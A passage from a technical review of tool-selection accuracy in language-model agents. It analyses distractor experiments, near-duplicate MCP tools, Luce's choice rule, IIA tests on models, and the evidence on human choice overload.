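|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: from another branch of mathematics | 31% | 31% | 36% | 42% |
| Level 2: random | 33% | 33% | 35% | 44% |
| Level 3: from the same branch | 30% | 34% | 34% | 35% |
| Level 4: closest embeddings | 39% | 37% | 33% | 36% |
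| Level 5: most shared keywords, then closest embeddings | 36% | 35% | 35% | 39% |

Neither similarity nor number has a consistent effect. If anything, the model did better with 50 distractors than with five, averaging 39% against 34%.

A likely reason is that many of these distractors are useful. When Choi and colleagues removed the correct tools, Llama solved 9% of the same problems with five level 1 distractors and 34% with fifty. So even tools from another branch of mathematics could often replace the intended ones if there were enough of them. The pool also contains tools that originally had the same name and were given suffixes to distinguish them, such as `solve_linear_a` and `solve_linear_b`. A model that picks the wrong one may still get the right answer.

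For other models, the correct tools made too little difference for the test to detect wrong choices. Qwen2.5-7B solved 78% of the four-step problems with the correct tools and 71% with five level 1 distractors in their place. The newer GPT-5 scored about 99% in every condition and called a tool in only 3.9% of problems when given only the correct tools.

Choi and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that similar distractors do more harm in longer problems. GPT-4o-mini's scores on seven-step problems move in steps of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were only about 15 such problems. Its average score on them was higher with level 5 distractors (37%) than with level 1 (28%). A better measure of harm is the share of problems solved with only the correct tools that a model still solved after the researchers added distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B, this share fell from 94.3% at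 level 1 to 86.9% at level 5. It stayed near 90% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 66.1% to 73.0% for Llama.

### Nine unlike tools and one close pair

In *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with tools that mostly had little in common. The benchmark measures how well software can repair faulty tool descriptions, so each of its 20 tools has a deliberately flawed description and a good one. The agent saw the tool it needed either by itself or alongside four or nine others.

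Huang's cost index divides the number of calls an agent makes by the fewest needed, with a penalty of 25 calls for a wrong answer. With the flawed descriptions, the index was 13.3 and 13.8 in two runs with one tool, 13.3 in both runs with five, and 13.7 with ten. Adding up to nine unlike tools made no visible difference to the index. Calls to a wrong tool are a more direct measure, and the agent made none in 2,064 sessions with five or ten tools, whether the descriptions were flawed or good.

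Wrong calls appeared only after a language model had rewritten the descriptions. Across four sets of results, they ranged from 1 of 391 calls to 11 of 388, and all of them called `capability_probe` instead of `regional_index`. These were the two most similar tools in the collection. The original description of `regional_index` was "Search the regional document index for a region." The rewrite added, correctly, that the user must have permission for the region, and this mention of access rights evidently made `capability_probe` look relevant. The wording alone caused the confusion, since what the tools did had not changed.

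Making one tool's description more accurate can therefore make it harder for the model to pick the right tool from the whole set. Huang saw this again in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test that deliberately includes functions that are almost right for a request. Rewriting one description there lowered the model's rate of choosing the right function from 100% to 87.5%.

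### How often real tools look alike

In the experiments with similar distractors, every list of tools included one that closely resembled the correct tool. To find out how common such close resemblances are, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 servers from the official MCP registry as it stood on 22 August 2026. Only 195 started, and these offered 2,766 tools. Afsar called a tool a near-duplicate if its name and description had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with those of another tool, and applied the same measure to two benchmark collections.

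| Collection | Exact repeats in the original files | Near-duplicates after removing repeats | Near-duplicates on another server or in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP tools | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Every near-duplicate among the real tools was on the same server as the tool it resembled. They tend to be families such as `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x`, which a developer naturally describes in similar wording. An agent connected to one large server may therefore have to choose between similar tools more often than one connected to several small servers on unrelated subjects.

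BFCL has about six times the rate of near-duplicates, and nearly all of them are in different tasks. They do no harm when a model sees one task's tools at a time, but they matter when researchers pool the tools to build larger menus or find similar distractors. Shen and colleagues drew on an earlier version of BFCL, so some of their similar distractors may have been near-copies of the correct tool. UltraTool, another synthetic collection, has fewer near-duplicates than the real tools, so the problem is specific to BFCL.

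The 2.8% figure probably understates how many real tools a model could confuse. Afsar's cosine similarity uses weighted counts of words and word pairs, so it misses tools that describe the same job in different words. The threshold is also fairly strict. On plain word counts, `create_event` and `update_event` have a cosine similarity of 0.67, which would fall below the threshold.

The absence of near-duplicate tools across servers also needs careful interpretation. The registry listed 24,135 servers, so if a tool had one near-duplicate on another server, a sample of 195 would include that server less than 1% of the time. The result shows that servers picked at random rarely have near-duplicate tools, but people don't pick servers at random. A company that connects two project trackers, for example, has chosen them because they do related things.

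### Shared names and overlapping jobs

Microsoft researchers examined a larger collection of tools for a wider problem, which *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* calls "tool-space interference". Tools or agents that are reasonable on their own can make an agent less effective when it has them together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

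A survey of 12,643 tools on 1,470 servers from two public registries found that 775 of them, about 6%, shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. Some software, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, won't run if two tools have the same name. Claude Code avoids the clash by adding a prefix to each name, but the model still has to decide which search tool suits the request.

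Many other names differ only slightly. The survey lists more than twenty variants for web search, including `websearch`, `search_web`, `web_search_exa` and `duckduckgo_web_search`. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that Anthropic has identified wrong tool selection as one of the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names.

As with near-duplicates, how often this matters depends on which servers people combine. If a user connected ten of the 1,470 at random, the chance that two or more had a tool called `search` would be about 2%. The chance would be far higher for someone who connects several research services.

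Tools can also interfere with each other when they aren't similar. The researchers describe an agent that can work with GitHub through a web browser, the command line or GitHub's MCP server. Any of the three could complete many tasks, but if the agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. The agent can therefore fail because it mixed tools, even though each choice may be defensible. Neither tests that score a single choice nor measures of textual similarity detect this kind of failure.

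### What remains for the number of tools

The comparisons by Li and by Shen and colleagues show that similar options can lower selection accuracy when the menu size stays the same, at least for models from 2024. Similarity could also explain Li's main curve without a separate effect of library size, provided that skills from one category are about as confusable as Li's competitors. In Li's fitted equation, accuracy halves at roughly 90 skills, and in a library of that size each skill has on average 1.8 others from its category. In the competitor experiment, two competitors per skill lowered accuracy by 17 to 63 points in libraries of at most 60 skills, a range that includes a drop of half.

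Li comes closest to testing the number of skills separately from their similarity, in a series that gave each skill one close competitor while the library grew from 10 skills to 40. Li reports that competitors lowered accuracy at every library size, by 7 to 30 points across the sizes and two models. That range is wide enough to hide a moderate effect of the number of skills.

Dissimilar tools did no measurable harm in any of these experiments, but the menus were small, with 5 tools in Shen and colleagues' work, 10 in Huang's and 20 in Li's. Score margins between options can shrink for some time before accuracy falls, so 100% accuracy at 20 skills doesn't show whether the choices were becoming closer. GPT-5.4 performed no worse with 500 irrelevant tools in GatewayBench, but that test did not score which tool the model chose.

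A direct test would use 200 skills that don't closely resemble each other and score only whether the agent picks the right one. Li's library can't supply such a set because it has 40 categories, so any selection of more than 40 skills must include at least two from the same category.

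## What a model of noisy choice predicts

A chooser that makes occasional mistakes will make more of them when it has more tools to choose from, even if it compares any two tools as well as before, because each added tool is another one it could mistake for the right one. The random-utility model, which economists and psychologists developed to describe human choices, predicts the size of this effect. If accuracy falls faster than this model predicts, there must be another cause.

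### Fixed values and random noise

In a random-utility model, each option *i* has a fixed value *v*ᵢ. The chooser adds random noise εᵢ to each value and picks the option with the highest total:

*U*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ + εᵢ.

For an agent, the value is how well a tool suits the request according to the model's scores. The noise is whatever makes that score too high or too low in a particular case, such as unlucky wording. The agent picks a wrong tool when that tool's noise is large enough to make up for its lower value.

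If the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the probability of choosing option *i* is

P(*i*) = *e*^*v*ᵢ / (*e*^*v*₁ + *e*^*v*₂ + … + *e*^*v*_N).

Psychologists call this Luce's rule, and economists call it the multinomial logit model. R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 without assuming any noise. Rodríguez explains that Luce started from the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* identifies the result as Theorem 3 of Luce's monograph. The economist Daniel McFadden brought the formula into statistical practice with a 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and later recalled in *Access Magazine* that he had drawn on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

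Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a language model answering with one randomly sampled token is exactly a random-utility chooser with Gumbel noise. The values are the raw scores the model computes for each token, and the temperature setting determines the amount of noise. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Li used that setting, so the noise term for those experiments has to represent differences between requests, and we can only assume that it follows a Gumbel distribution.

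### More tools, same ability

Suppose the correct tool's value is *d* higher than that of every distractor. Dividing the top and bottom of Luce's rule by the correct tool's term gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)*e*^(−*d*)).

With *d* = 6, the model prefers the correct tool to any single distractor by about 403 to 1. Its accuracy still falls considerably on a long menu:

| Menu | Accuracy |
|---|---|
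| 2 tools | 99.8% |
| 10 tools | 97.8% |
| 100 tools | 80.3% |
| 200 tools | 67.0% |
| 10 tools, including one close rival with *d* = 1 | 72.1% |

The odds of choosing the right tool over any one ordinary distractor are 403 to 1 in every row, so this chooser is no worse at comparing tools when 200 are available than when two are. It makes more errors with 200 only because there are more distractors it could pick.

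Replacing one of the nine distractors with a close rival lowers the predicted chance of choosing the right tool by 25.7 percentage points, more than adding 90 ordinary tools does. A rival with *d* = 1 has the same effect as about 148 (*e*⁵) distractors with *d* = 6. Merging two easily confused tools could therefore help more than removing a hundred unrelated ones.

When distractors are very different from the correct tool, even a huge menu lowers accuracy very little. With *d* = 12, a menu of 1,000 tools lowers it by 0.6 points. GPT-5.4's unchanged score with 500 irrelevant tools in GatewayBench is consistent with any *d* above about 10, if that test could have missed a loss of two points. Luce's rule never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, but Horan points out that real data almost always include options that nobody chooses. For tool menus, a large *d* usually makes a distractor's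 probability close enough to zero.

### A test based on the odds of error

The formula gives a simple test of whether a chooser gets worse at comparing options as the menu grows. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the accuracy, which come to (N − 1)*e*^(−*d*). Taking logarithms gives

ln(odds of error) = ln(N − 1) − *d*.

If *d* is constant, plotting the log-odds of error against ln(N − 1) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Pure guessing (*d* = 0) also gives a slope of 1, so the test needs no separate correction for luck. A steeper slope means that comparisons get worse as tools are added, or that the tools added later are harder to tell apart from the right one.

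The scores Lin and colleagues measured on 1,000 HotpotQA questions allow a rough version of this test. Going from 5 candidates to 160 multiplies the number of wrong ones by 39.75, so the odds of error should rise by the same factor. For Phi-4-mini, they rose by a factor of 18.2, from 12/88 to 71.3/28.7. The slope is ln 18.2 / ln 39.75, or 0.79.

| Model | Slope | Luce's rule predicts at N = 160 | Measured at N = 160 |
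|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.79 | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 33.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.71 | 78.1% | 91.2% |

The predictions use each model's accuracy with 5 candidates to estimate *d*. All three models did better with 160 candidates than Luce's rule predicts, so these scores are no evidence that long lists made them worse at comparing. Qwen's slope is uncertain because the model made only about seven errors with 5 candidates. The slope would have been 0.94 with three errors and 0.52 with 14.

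### Why the slope can be below 1

Differences in difficulty between questions flatten the slope. Suppose half of the questions have *d* = 6 and the other half *d* = 3:

| Questions | N = 5 | N = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half (*d* = 6) | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Hard half (*d* = 3) | 83.4% | 11.2% |
| All | 91.2% | 41.5% |

Each half has a slope of exactly 1, but the combined scores have a slope of 0.73. By N = 160 the chooser has already lost most of the hard questions, so they can't add many more errors, while the easy ones still hold up fairly well. In general, if *p* is the accuracy on each question and *p̄* is the average, the slope at any given menu size is

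slope = 1 − Var(*p*) / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)].

The variance can't be negative, so a mixture of questions with constant *d* can lower the slope but never raise it above 1.

The predictions also depend on the shape of the noise. A normal distribution has a thinner tail than a Gumbel one, so a wrong option is less likely to be chosen through extreme luck, and extra options lower accuracy less. With normal noise and equally difficult questions, extrapolating from the scores at N = 5 gives scores at N = 160 of about 43% for Phi-4-mini, 65% for Llama and 90% for Qwen. The last two are close to what Lin and colleagues measured, but Phi-4-mini did much worse, so whether its score at N = 160 looks good or bad depends on the assumed noise.

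A test can also produce a low slope by adding the closest rivals first. In the test by Shen and colleagues, adding one similar tool lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 78.0%. Under Luce's rule, four equally close rivals would have lowered it to about 51%, but measured accuracy with four was 69.75%, presumably because the later additions were less similar than the first.

The results on MIMIC, the hospital-records test, look less favourable. GPT-5.4's slope was 0.80 between 5 and 160 candidates and 0.92 between 160 and 640, but Phi-4-mini's slope between 5 and 160 was 1.10. With 200 records, the 95% interval for that slope runs from about 0.93 to 1.27, so the true slope may be 1. But some diagnoses must be harder than others, which should have pulled the slope well below 1, so Phi-4-mini probably got worse at comparing candidates as the list grew. One likely reason is its strong preference for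 the front of the list, which would make it rate a correct diagnosis lower when it appears near the end.

### A steeper curve for skills

Li's results fall faster than Luce's rule allows. Li fitted the accuracy curve with the equation

accuracy = *a* / (1 + (N/*k*)^*g*),

where *a* is the accuracy with very few skills, *k* is the library size at which accuracy has fallen to half of *a*, and *g* controls how steeply it falls. The fit gave *k* = 91.8 and *g* = 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and *k* = 83.5 and *g* = 1.56 for GPT-4o. For both models *a* was about 0.97. The stronger model has the lower *k*, which Li thinks may be an accident of fitting so few points.

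When *a* and *g* are both 1, the equation is nearly Luce's rule, with *k* in place of *e*^*d* and N in place of N − 1. The exponent *g* is then the slope from the previous test. With *g* = 1 and the same values of *a* and *k*, GPT-4o-mini would have scored 80% with 20 skills and 31% with 200, whereas the fitted curve gives 90% and 20%.

The equation is smooth and has no threshold at *k*, although Li describes the drop in accuracy as a phase transition, similar to what happens when a task exceeds a person's working memory. Accuracy falls fastest at about 42 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 32 for GPT-4o, well before it has halved. Li's theory also includes a term for similarity between skills, but the fitted equation omits it, so any effect of similarity has to appear in *k* and *g*.

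Li suggests that the sharp drop reflects the accumulation of confusable pairs as the library grows. Modelling simple choosers with constant ability can test whether this accumulation is enough to explain the drop. One such chooser is the model from the previous section, which guesses among the skills in the right category. It would score the same if it always picked one fixed skill in each category.

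Li notes that the five skill templates in a category vary in specificity. Another hypothetical chooser always picks one broad template when it is available, even for requests meant for the other four. Two narrower templates lose only to the broad one, and each of the last two loses to the broad one and to one of the narrower pair.

| Library size | Guesses within the category | Broad templates win | Fitted curve, GPT-4o-mini | Fitted curve, GPT-4o |
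|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| 50 | 61% | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| 100 | 39% | 50% | 45% | 42% |
| 150 | 27% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The fitted curves lie almost entirely between those of the two choosers, neither of which gets worse at comparing skills. A growing number of skills that are hard to tell from the right one is therefore enough to produce the steep fall in accuracy, without overload.

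That doesn't rule out overload either. Li puts the measured accuracy with 20 skills at about 95%, which is higher than either chooser's accuracy, so the real decline was a little steeper than the fitted one. A longer prompt or weaker comparisons could account for the difference. The second chooser is also only one of many possible arrangements, and one could easily invent another that fits better.

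The paper doesn't show how similar the templates are. Its appendix lists examples such as "Calculate Sum" and "Translate to French" but never all five templates from one category. The competitors it lists from the controlled similarity experiment are near-synonyms. For example, "Write Email" competes with "Compose Email" and "Draft Email", although the main text describes competitors as performing different operations. If the templates in the main library are equally similar, no model could score much above 20% with all 200 skills, because the answer key accepts only one of five interchangeable options.

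### Buses and duplicate tools

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing option *a* over option *b* are *e*^(*v*ₐ − *v*_b), regardless of what other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It seems reasonable when a weather tool is added to a menu of calendar tools, but much less so when the new tool is nearly the same as an existing one.

The standard counterexample, which Rodríguez also uses, involves a train, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose half of travellers take the train and half take the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Luce's rule requires the train and the red bus to keep their even odds, so each of the three gets a third of the travellers. But the train would presumably keep its half, and the two buses would split the rest. The odds of the train against the red bus would then be 2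 to 1, which violates IIA.

Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it, in which preferences for different options can be correlated. Whatever makes a traveller like the red bus can then also make her like the blue one.

A developer can create the same situation by connecting two servers with overlapping tools. Suppose a user asks for a new appointment and the model picks `create_event` 80% of the time and `update_event` 20%. A second server then adds another `update_event`. Under Luce's rule, accuracy falls to 67%, and the model picks each `update_event` 17% of the time. A model that treated the two copies as one option would violate IIA, but its accuracy would stay at 80%, and it would pick each copy 10% of the time.

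### What counts as a violation

Extra tools can lower the correct tool's score without violating IIA. In the earlier calendar example, they halved the probability of `find_events`, but its odds against `create_event` stayed at 7 to 2, as Luce's rule requires.

The margins Lin and colleagues report can't test independence of irrelevant alternatives, because they compare the correct candidate with whichever distractor scores highest at each list size. For one model, the probability of the correct candidate fell from 0.88 to 0.44 as the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates, while the strongest distractor's rose from 0.11 to 0.22. Under Luce's rule, adding options can never raise the probability of an existing one, so the strongest distractor on the longer list was probably, in most cases, one that wasn't on the shorter list.

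A proper test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) measures the odds between the same two tools before and after adding a third. For example, an experimenter could start with `find_events` and `create_event`, then add `get_forecast`. IIA fails if the odds change more than they do between repeated runs with the same tools. The experimenter also needs to control the order of the tools, since adding one can change the positions of the others.

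Luce's original axiom covers every possible menu, and 20 tools can form more than a million menus. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that collecting data for all the required menus is often infeasible. Researchers therefore test a selection of menus, which can show that a model violates IIA but can't prove that the model always satisfies it.

### Choosing between portfolios

Two studies from 2026 tested IIA in language models, though neither involved tool calls. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between two investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. They then added a third portfolio with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. They varied the order of the options to cancel out position bias.

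Their proof guarantees constant odds only for a fixed prompt. When the prompt gains an option, the model computes new scores for everything on the menu, and the difference between two of those scores may change. Their IIA index is 1 if the odds between the original portfolios stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. If the log-odds change by *D*, the index is

2 / (1 + *e*^|*D*|).

No model came close to satisfying IIA perfectly. The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.503 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In a single comparison, an index of 0.5 would mean that the inferior option had tripled the odds or cut them to a third, and an index of 0.122 would mean that it had changed them by a factor of about 15.

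Despite these changes, every model still preferred the better portfolio whenever one beat the other on both return and risk. The models' preferences between pairs of portfolios were almost always consistent with a single ranking. The extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio over another, which affects its choice only when the two are nearly tied.

The index also penalises models whose scores respond more strongly to differences in expected return. One extra percentage point of expected return raised Gemma's log-odds by 1.482 but Llama's by only 0.039. At those rates, Gemma's average index is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's to about 4.1. The conversion is rough because it uses averages, but it reverses the order of the two models.

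### A pre-registered test on text classification

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested how the decision model Jev assigns labels to banking requests, other user requests and news articles. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls. The main run cost $6.79.

For each text, the researchers compared the correct label with the strongest wrong label, first with only those two available and then with a third added. They averaged over the possible label orders and used repeated calls to subtract random variation. The main results cover 647 texts for which both original labels had a realistic chance of being chosen.

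Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than the random variation. On the two sets of user requests, the typical systematic change in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.22 to 1.68. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Normalisation can't explain these changes, because it lowers both labels' probabilities by the same proportion and leaves their odds unchanged.

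Most added labels had little effect on the final choice. Across all the banking requests, adding one that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label created a test much like the blue bus. Luce's rule predicts that the paraphrase would reduce the correct label's average probability from 0.656 to about 0.49. Tversky's elimination by aspects, an alternative theory in which a chooser discards options step by step according to their features, predicts that the correct label would lose nothing and the two versions of the wrong label would split its share evenly. Jev's results were much closer to Tversky's prediction. The correct label kept a probability of 0.640, but the paraphrase took only about a third of the wrong label's share rather than half.

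The distortion grew as Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels. The typical change in log-odds rose from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255, which is enough to multiply or divide the odds by almost 2.8. Accuracy fell much less, from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. A developer who lets an agent act only when the model's probability exceeds a threshold would therefore need to reset the threshold after changing the set of options, even if accuracy looked stable.

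Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the changes in odds, but accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when Jev was given the options together. Comparing options evidently made Jev more accurate, even though it made the probabilities depend on which options were offered.

A similar trade-off appeared in an exploratory comparison with Kev-4B, a model that scores every label independently and normalises them. Adding one label barely changed its odds between the original two, as IIA requires. But on 283 difficult texts, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two labels to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Kev-4B's slope in the log-odds test was only 0.14 because the strongest wrong label was on the list from the start.

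## Comparison with human choice overload

Under Luce's rule, a chooser of constant ability makes more mistakes on a longer menu simply because it has more wrong options to pick. Choice overload is the stronger claim that extra options make people choose worse, like their choice less, or give up. Psychologists tested it on shoppers and students, and some researchers use it to explain language models' errors on long lists. The human evidence is weak on average, and most of it concerns outcomes that a test of tool selection doesn't measure.

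### Jams, chocolates and an average near zero

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reviews the experiments that made choice overload famous, by Iyengar and Lepper (2000). They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, and gave everyone who came to the table a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. In a second experiment, participants picked a chocolate from 6 or 30, rated it, and could then take a box of chocolates or money as payment.

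| Outcome | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a jam | 30% | 3% |
| Satisfaction with the chosen chocolate, out of 7 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Took chocolates instead of money | 48% | 12% |

The larger jam table attracted more people, some of whom may not have meant to buy anything, so the original difference in purchase rates could be somewhat exaggerated. Scheibehenne later repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, about twice the original sample, and found no harm from the larger set. Two attempts to repeat the chocolate study, one with chocolates and one with jelly beans, also failed to reproduce the original result.

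Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. For each comparison, they computed an effect size *d*, the difference in outcome between the two sets divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Positive values indicate overload. The average *d* was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12, while the original jam study has a *d* of 0.77.

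An average near zero could hide real effects in both directions. The estimated variance of the true effects was 0.12, so 95% of them would fall between about −0.7 and 0.7 if they were normally distributed. But when the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared and the average stayed near zero. Published experiments reported more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 on the same scale.

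The size of the large set, which ranged from 10 to 300 options, did not predict how much overload occurred in an experiment. A curve that could rise and then fall explained only 2% of the variation. The experiments used different products and procedures, so comparing across them could miss a relationship that exists within a single experiment.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published a comment in the same journal issue, and Scheibehenne and colleagues answered it in their *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. Chernev and his co-authors published their own meta-analysis in 2015.

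### Conditions for overload

Some experiments found overload under one condition and none under another. The following effect sizes come from the collection that Scheibehenne and colleagues assembled.

| Options | Condition without overload | *d* | Condition with overload | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Clear prior preference | −0.36 | No clear preference | 0.72 |
| Pencils | One attribute each | −0.12 | Six attributes each | 0.81 |
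| MP3 players | Four attributes each | −0.28 | Nine attributes each | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The samples are small, with 21 people in each condition of the time-pressure experiment. In another experiment, more options lowered satisfaction only when the options weren't sorted into categories. In a third, people experienced overload when they knew they would have to justify their choice.

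According to the review, overload is unlikely if the chooser already knows what she wants or if one option is obviously better than the rest. In the usual test of tool selection, the request states what the user wants and only one tool can provide it. If agents resembled people in this respect, overload should be rare in such tests and more common when several tools could do the job, each with different strengths. A model may fail to see which tool is better, but if it can't tell `create_event` from `update_event`, their similarity is enough to explain the error without overload.

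Studies of human choice overload also measure different outcomes from tests of tool selection. None of the jams was a wrong choice, and a shopper who bought nothing may have made a sensible decision. Satisfaction and regret are feelings about a choice, whereas an agent's choice is marked correct or incorrect against an answer key. A person can pick the best of 30 chocolates and still wonder about the other 29. An agent may show no sign of difficulty when it picks a wrong tool. Iyengar and Lepper did have one result closer to performance, in which students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. However, they measured the quality of the essays, not whether students had picked the right topic.

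### A peak at 12 mugs

Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2026), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, propose a formula for how satisfaction changes with the number of options. They start from the probability *p*ᵢ that a person picks each option and compute the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choice is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Entropy is highest, at log₂ N, when a person is equally likely to pick any of the N options. Their measure of satisfaction, which they call effective information, is the distance from that state of indifference:

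*I* = log₂ N − *H*.

For two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, *H* is 0.47 bits and *I* is 0.53. In the worked example with 12 options, the most likely option has a probability of 0.14 and *I* is 0.04.

To test the formula, the researchers showed ceramic mugs to 240 students in six groups of 40. Each group saw a different number of mugs, from 4 to 24. The students rated every mug, and the researchers converted the average ratings into choice probabilities. Effective information and reported satisfaction both peaked at 12 mugs, and satisfaction was significantly lower at 4 and 24. Confusion and the sense of having too many options were much higher with 24 mugs than with 4.

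The match is less impressive than it looks, because the theory assumes an optimal number of options and doesn't derive it. Past that number, it treats the remaining options as equally likely, which makes effective information fall. The satisfaction question also seems closer to measuring confidence, since students rated their agreement with the statement that if they were to buy one mug, they would have chosen their first priority. The groups differed in age too, with students aged 18 to 23 making up 72.5% of the group with 4 mugs but 30% of the group with 12.

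For tools, the formula can favour a menu on which the agent makes more mistakes. Take a chooser that follows Luce's rule and prefers the correct tool to each distractor by 403 to 1, whatever the menu size:

| Tools | Accuracy | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 3.1 |
| 75 | 84.5% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 28.8% | 2.0 |

Effective information rises and then falls as the number of tools grows, even though this chooser has no processing limit, so the peak isn't evidence of overload by itself. It would also be a poor guide to the best menu size for an agent, because it occurs near 75 tools, where the chooser makes seven times as many errors as with 10.

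### Hick's law

Li bases part of the argument for a capacity limit on Hick's law, which describes how long people take to react when they have *n* equally likely alternatives:

reaction time = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1).

Here *a* is the time for everything except the choice, and *b* is the time added whenever *n* + 1 doubles. With *a* = 0.2 seconds and *b* = 0.15, a person would need 0.5 seconds for 3 alternatives, 0.65 for 7 and 0.8 for 15. Li cites work by Longstreth, which found that the relationship breaks down beyond about 8 alternatives, and proposes that models have a similar limit in their accuracy rather than their reaction time.

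That step needs an argument, because someone who takes longer over a bigger menu may still choose correctly. One possible argument is that a person can spend more time comparing options, while a model that writes its choice immediately has a fixed number of processing layers for the comparison. If those layers aren't enough, the model makes errors instead of slowing down. Letting the model reason before answering should then remove much of the decline in accuracy. When Lin and colleagues had models reason step by step, accuracy was higher but still fell as the list grew.

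The accuracy curve also has the wrong shape for Hick's law to apply directly. Going from 5 skills to 20 adds 1.8 to the logarithm in Hick's law, and going from 20 to 200 adds 3.3. In Li's main test, accuracy fell by about 75 percentage points between 20 and 200 skills. If accuracy fell in proportion to the logarithm, it should have dropped by about 42 points between 5 and 20 skills, but it rose slightly.

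Agents' response times don't follow Hick's law either. In Rai's test, average time per task rose from 3.4 to 20.5 seconds when the number of tools grew from 42 to 200. Under Hick's law, it would have risen by at most 41%, to 4.8 seconds. Much of the extra time presumably went into processing the longer prompt, which the law doesn't cover.

### Four signs of overload

If overload affects agents, their behavior should show patterns that random noise with constant ability would not produce. Four such patterns are worth looking for, though some are ambiguous.

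| Possible sign | What noise with constant ability predicts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, then falls | A steady decline if the correct tool is always on the menu |
| The agent declines to choose more often | Slightly fewer refusals |
| The agent relies more on the first or default option | More early choices if it already has a bias towards them |
| The agent gets worse at choosing between the same two options | No change in the odds between them |

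Li's results rise slightly between 5 and 20 skills and then fall. The scores of Qwen3-235B-2507 in MCPVerse also rise and then fall, though some of the tools added in that benchmark could do the task.

Noise can also make accuracy rise and then fall as the menu grows, when a bigger menu is more likely to include the correct tool. If the correct tool is on the menu for 85% of requests with 5 tools, 96% with 20 and 99% with 200, the chooser from the mug comparison would be right 84%, 92% and 66% of the time. A peak in accuracy is better evidence of overload when every menu contains the correct tool and no other tool could replace it, but then there is no obvious reason for extra tools to raise accuracy at first.

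An increase in refusals as options are added would be a much clearer sign of choice overload. In the jam study, the share of visitors who bought nothing rose from 70% with 6 jams to 97% with 24. If the 24 jams included the original six, no random-utility model with fixed values can produce that result, because in such a model adding options never makes an existing one more popular, and buying nothing was an option at both tables. The same reasoning applies to an agent that may decline to call a tool. If the correct tool has a weight of 403, each distractor 1 and declining 20, then under Luce's rule the agent declines in 4.6% of cases with 10 tools and 3.2% with 200.

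Most of the selection experiments can't test whether models choose nothing more often when they have more tools, because they asked for an answer every time. Lin and colleagues had models reply with a candidate's number, and Li instructed models to respond with only a skill's identifier. Li, Qiao and Gao allowed models to decline, which they almost never did, but the lists had no more than five tools. GatewayBench and MCPVerse used hundreds of tools and scored the finished task, so their success rates don't distinguish an agent that called nothing from one that called the wrong tool.

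Experimenters could use their logs, which normally record every call, to measure how often a model called no tool. They would need to compare that rate with the rate for a small set of tools, because a model may also skip tools when it can answer without them, as GPT-5 usually did in TOOLMATH.

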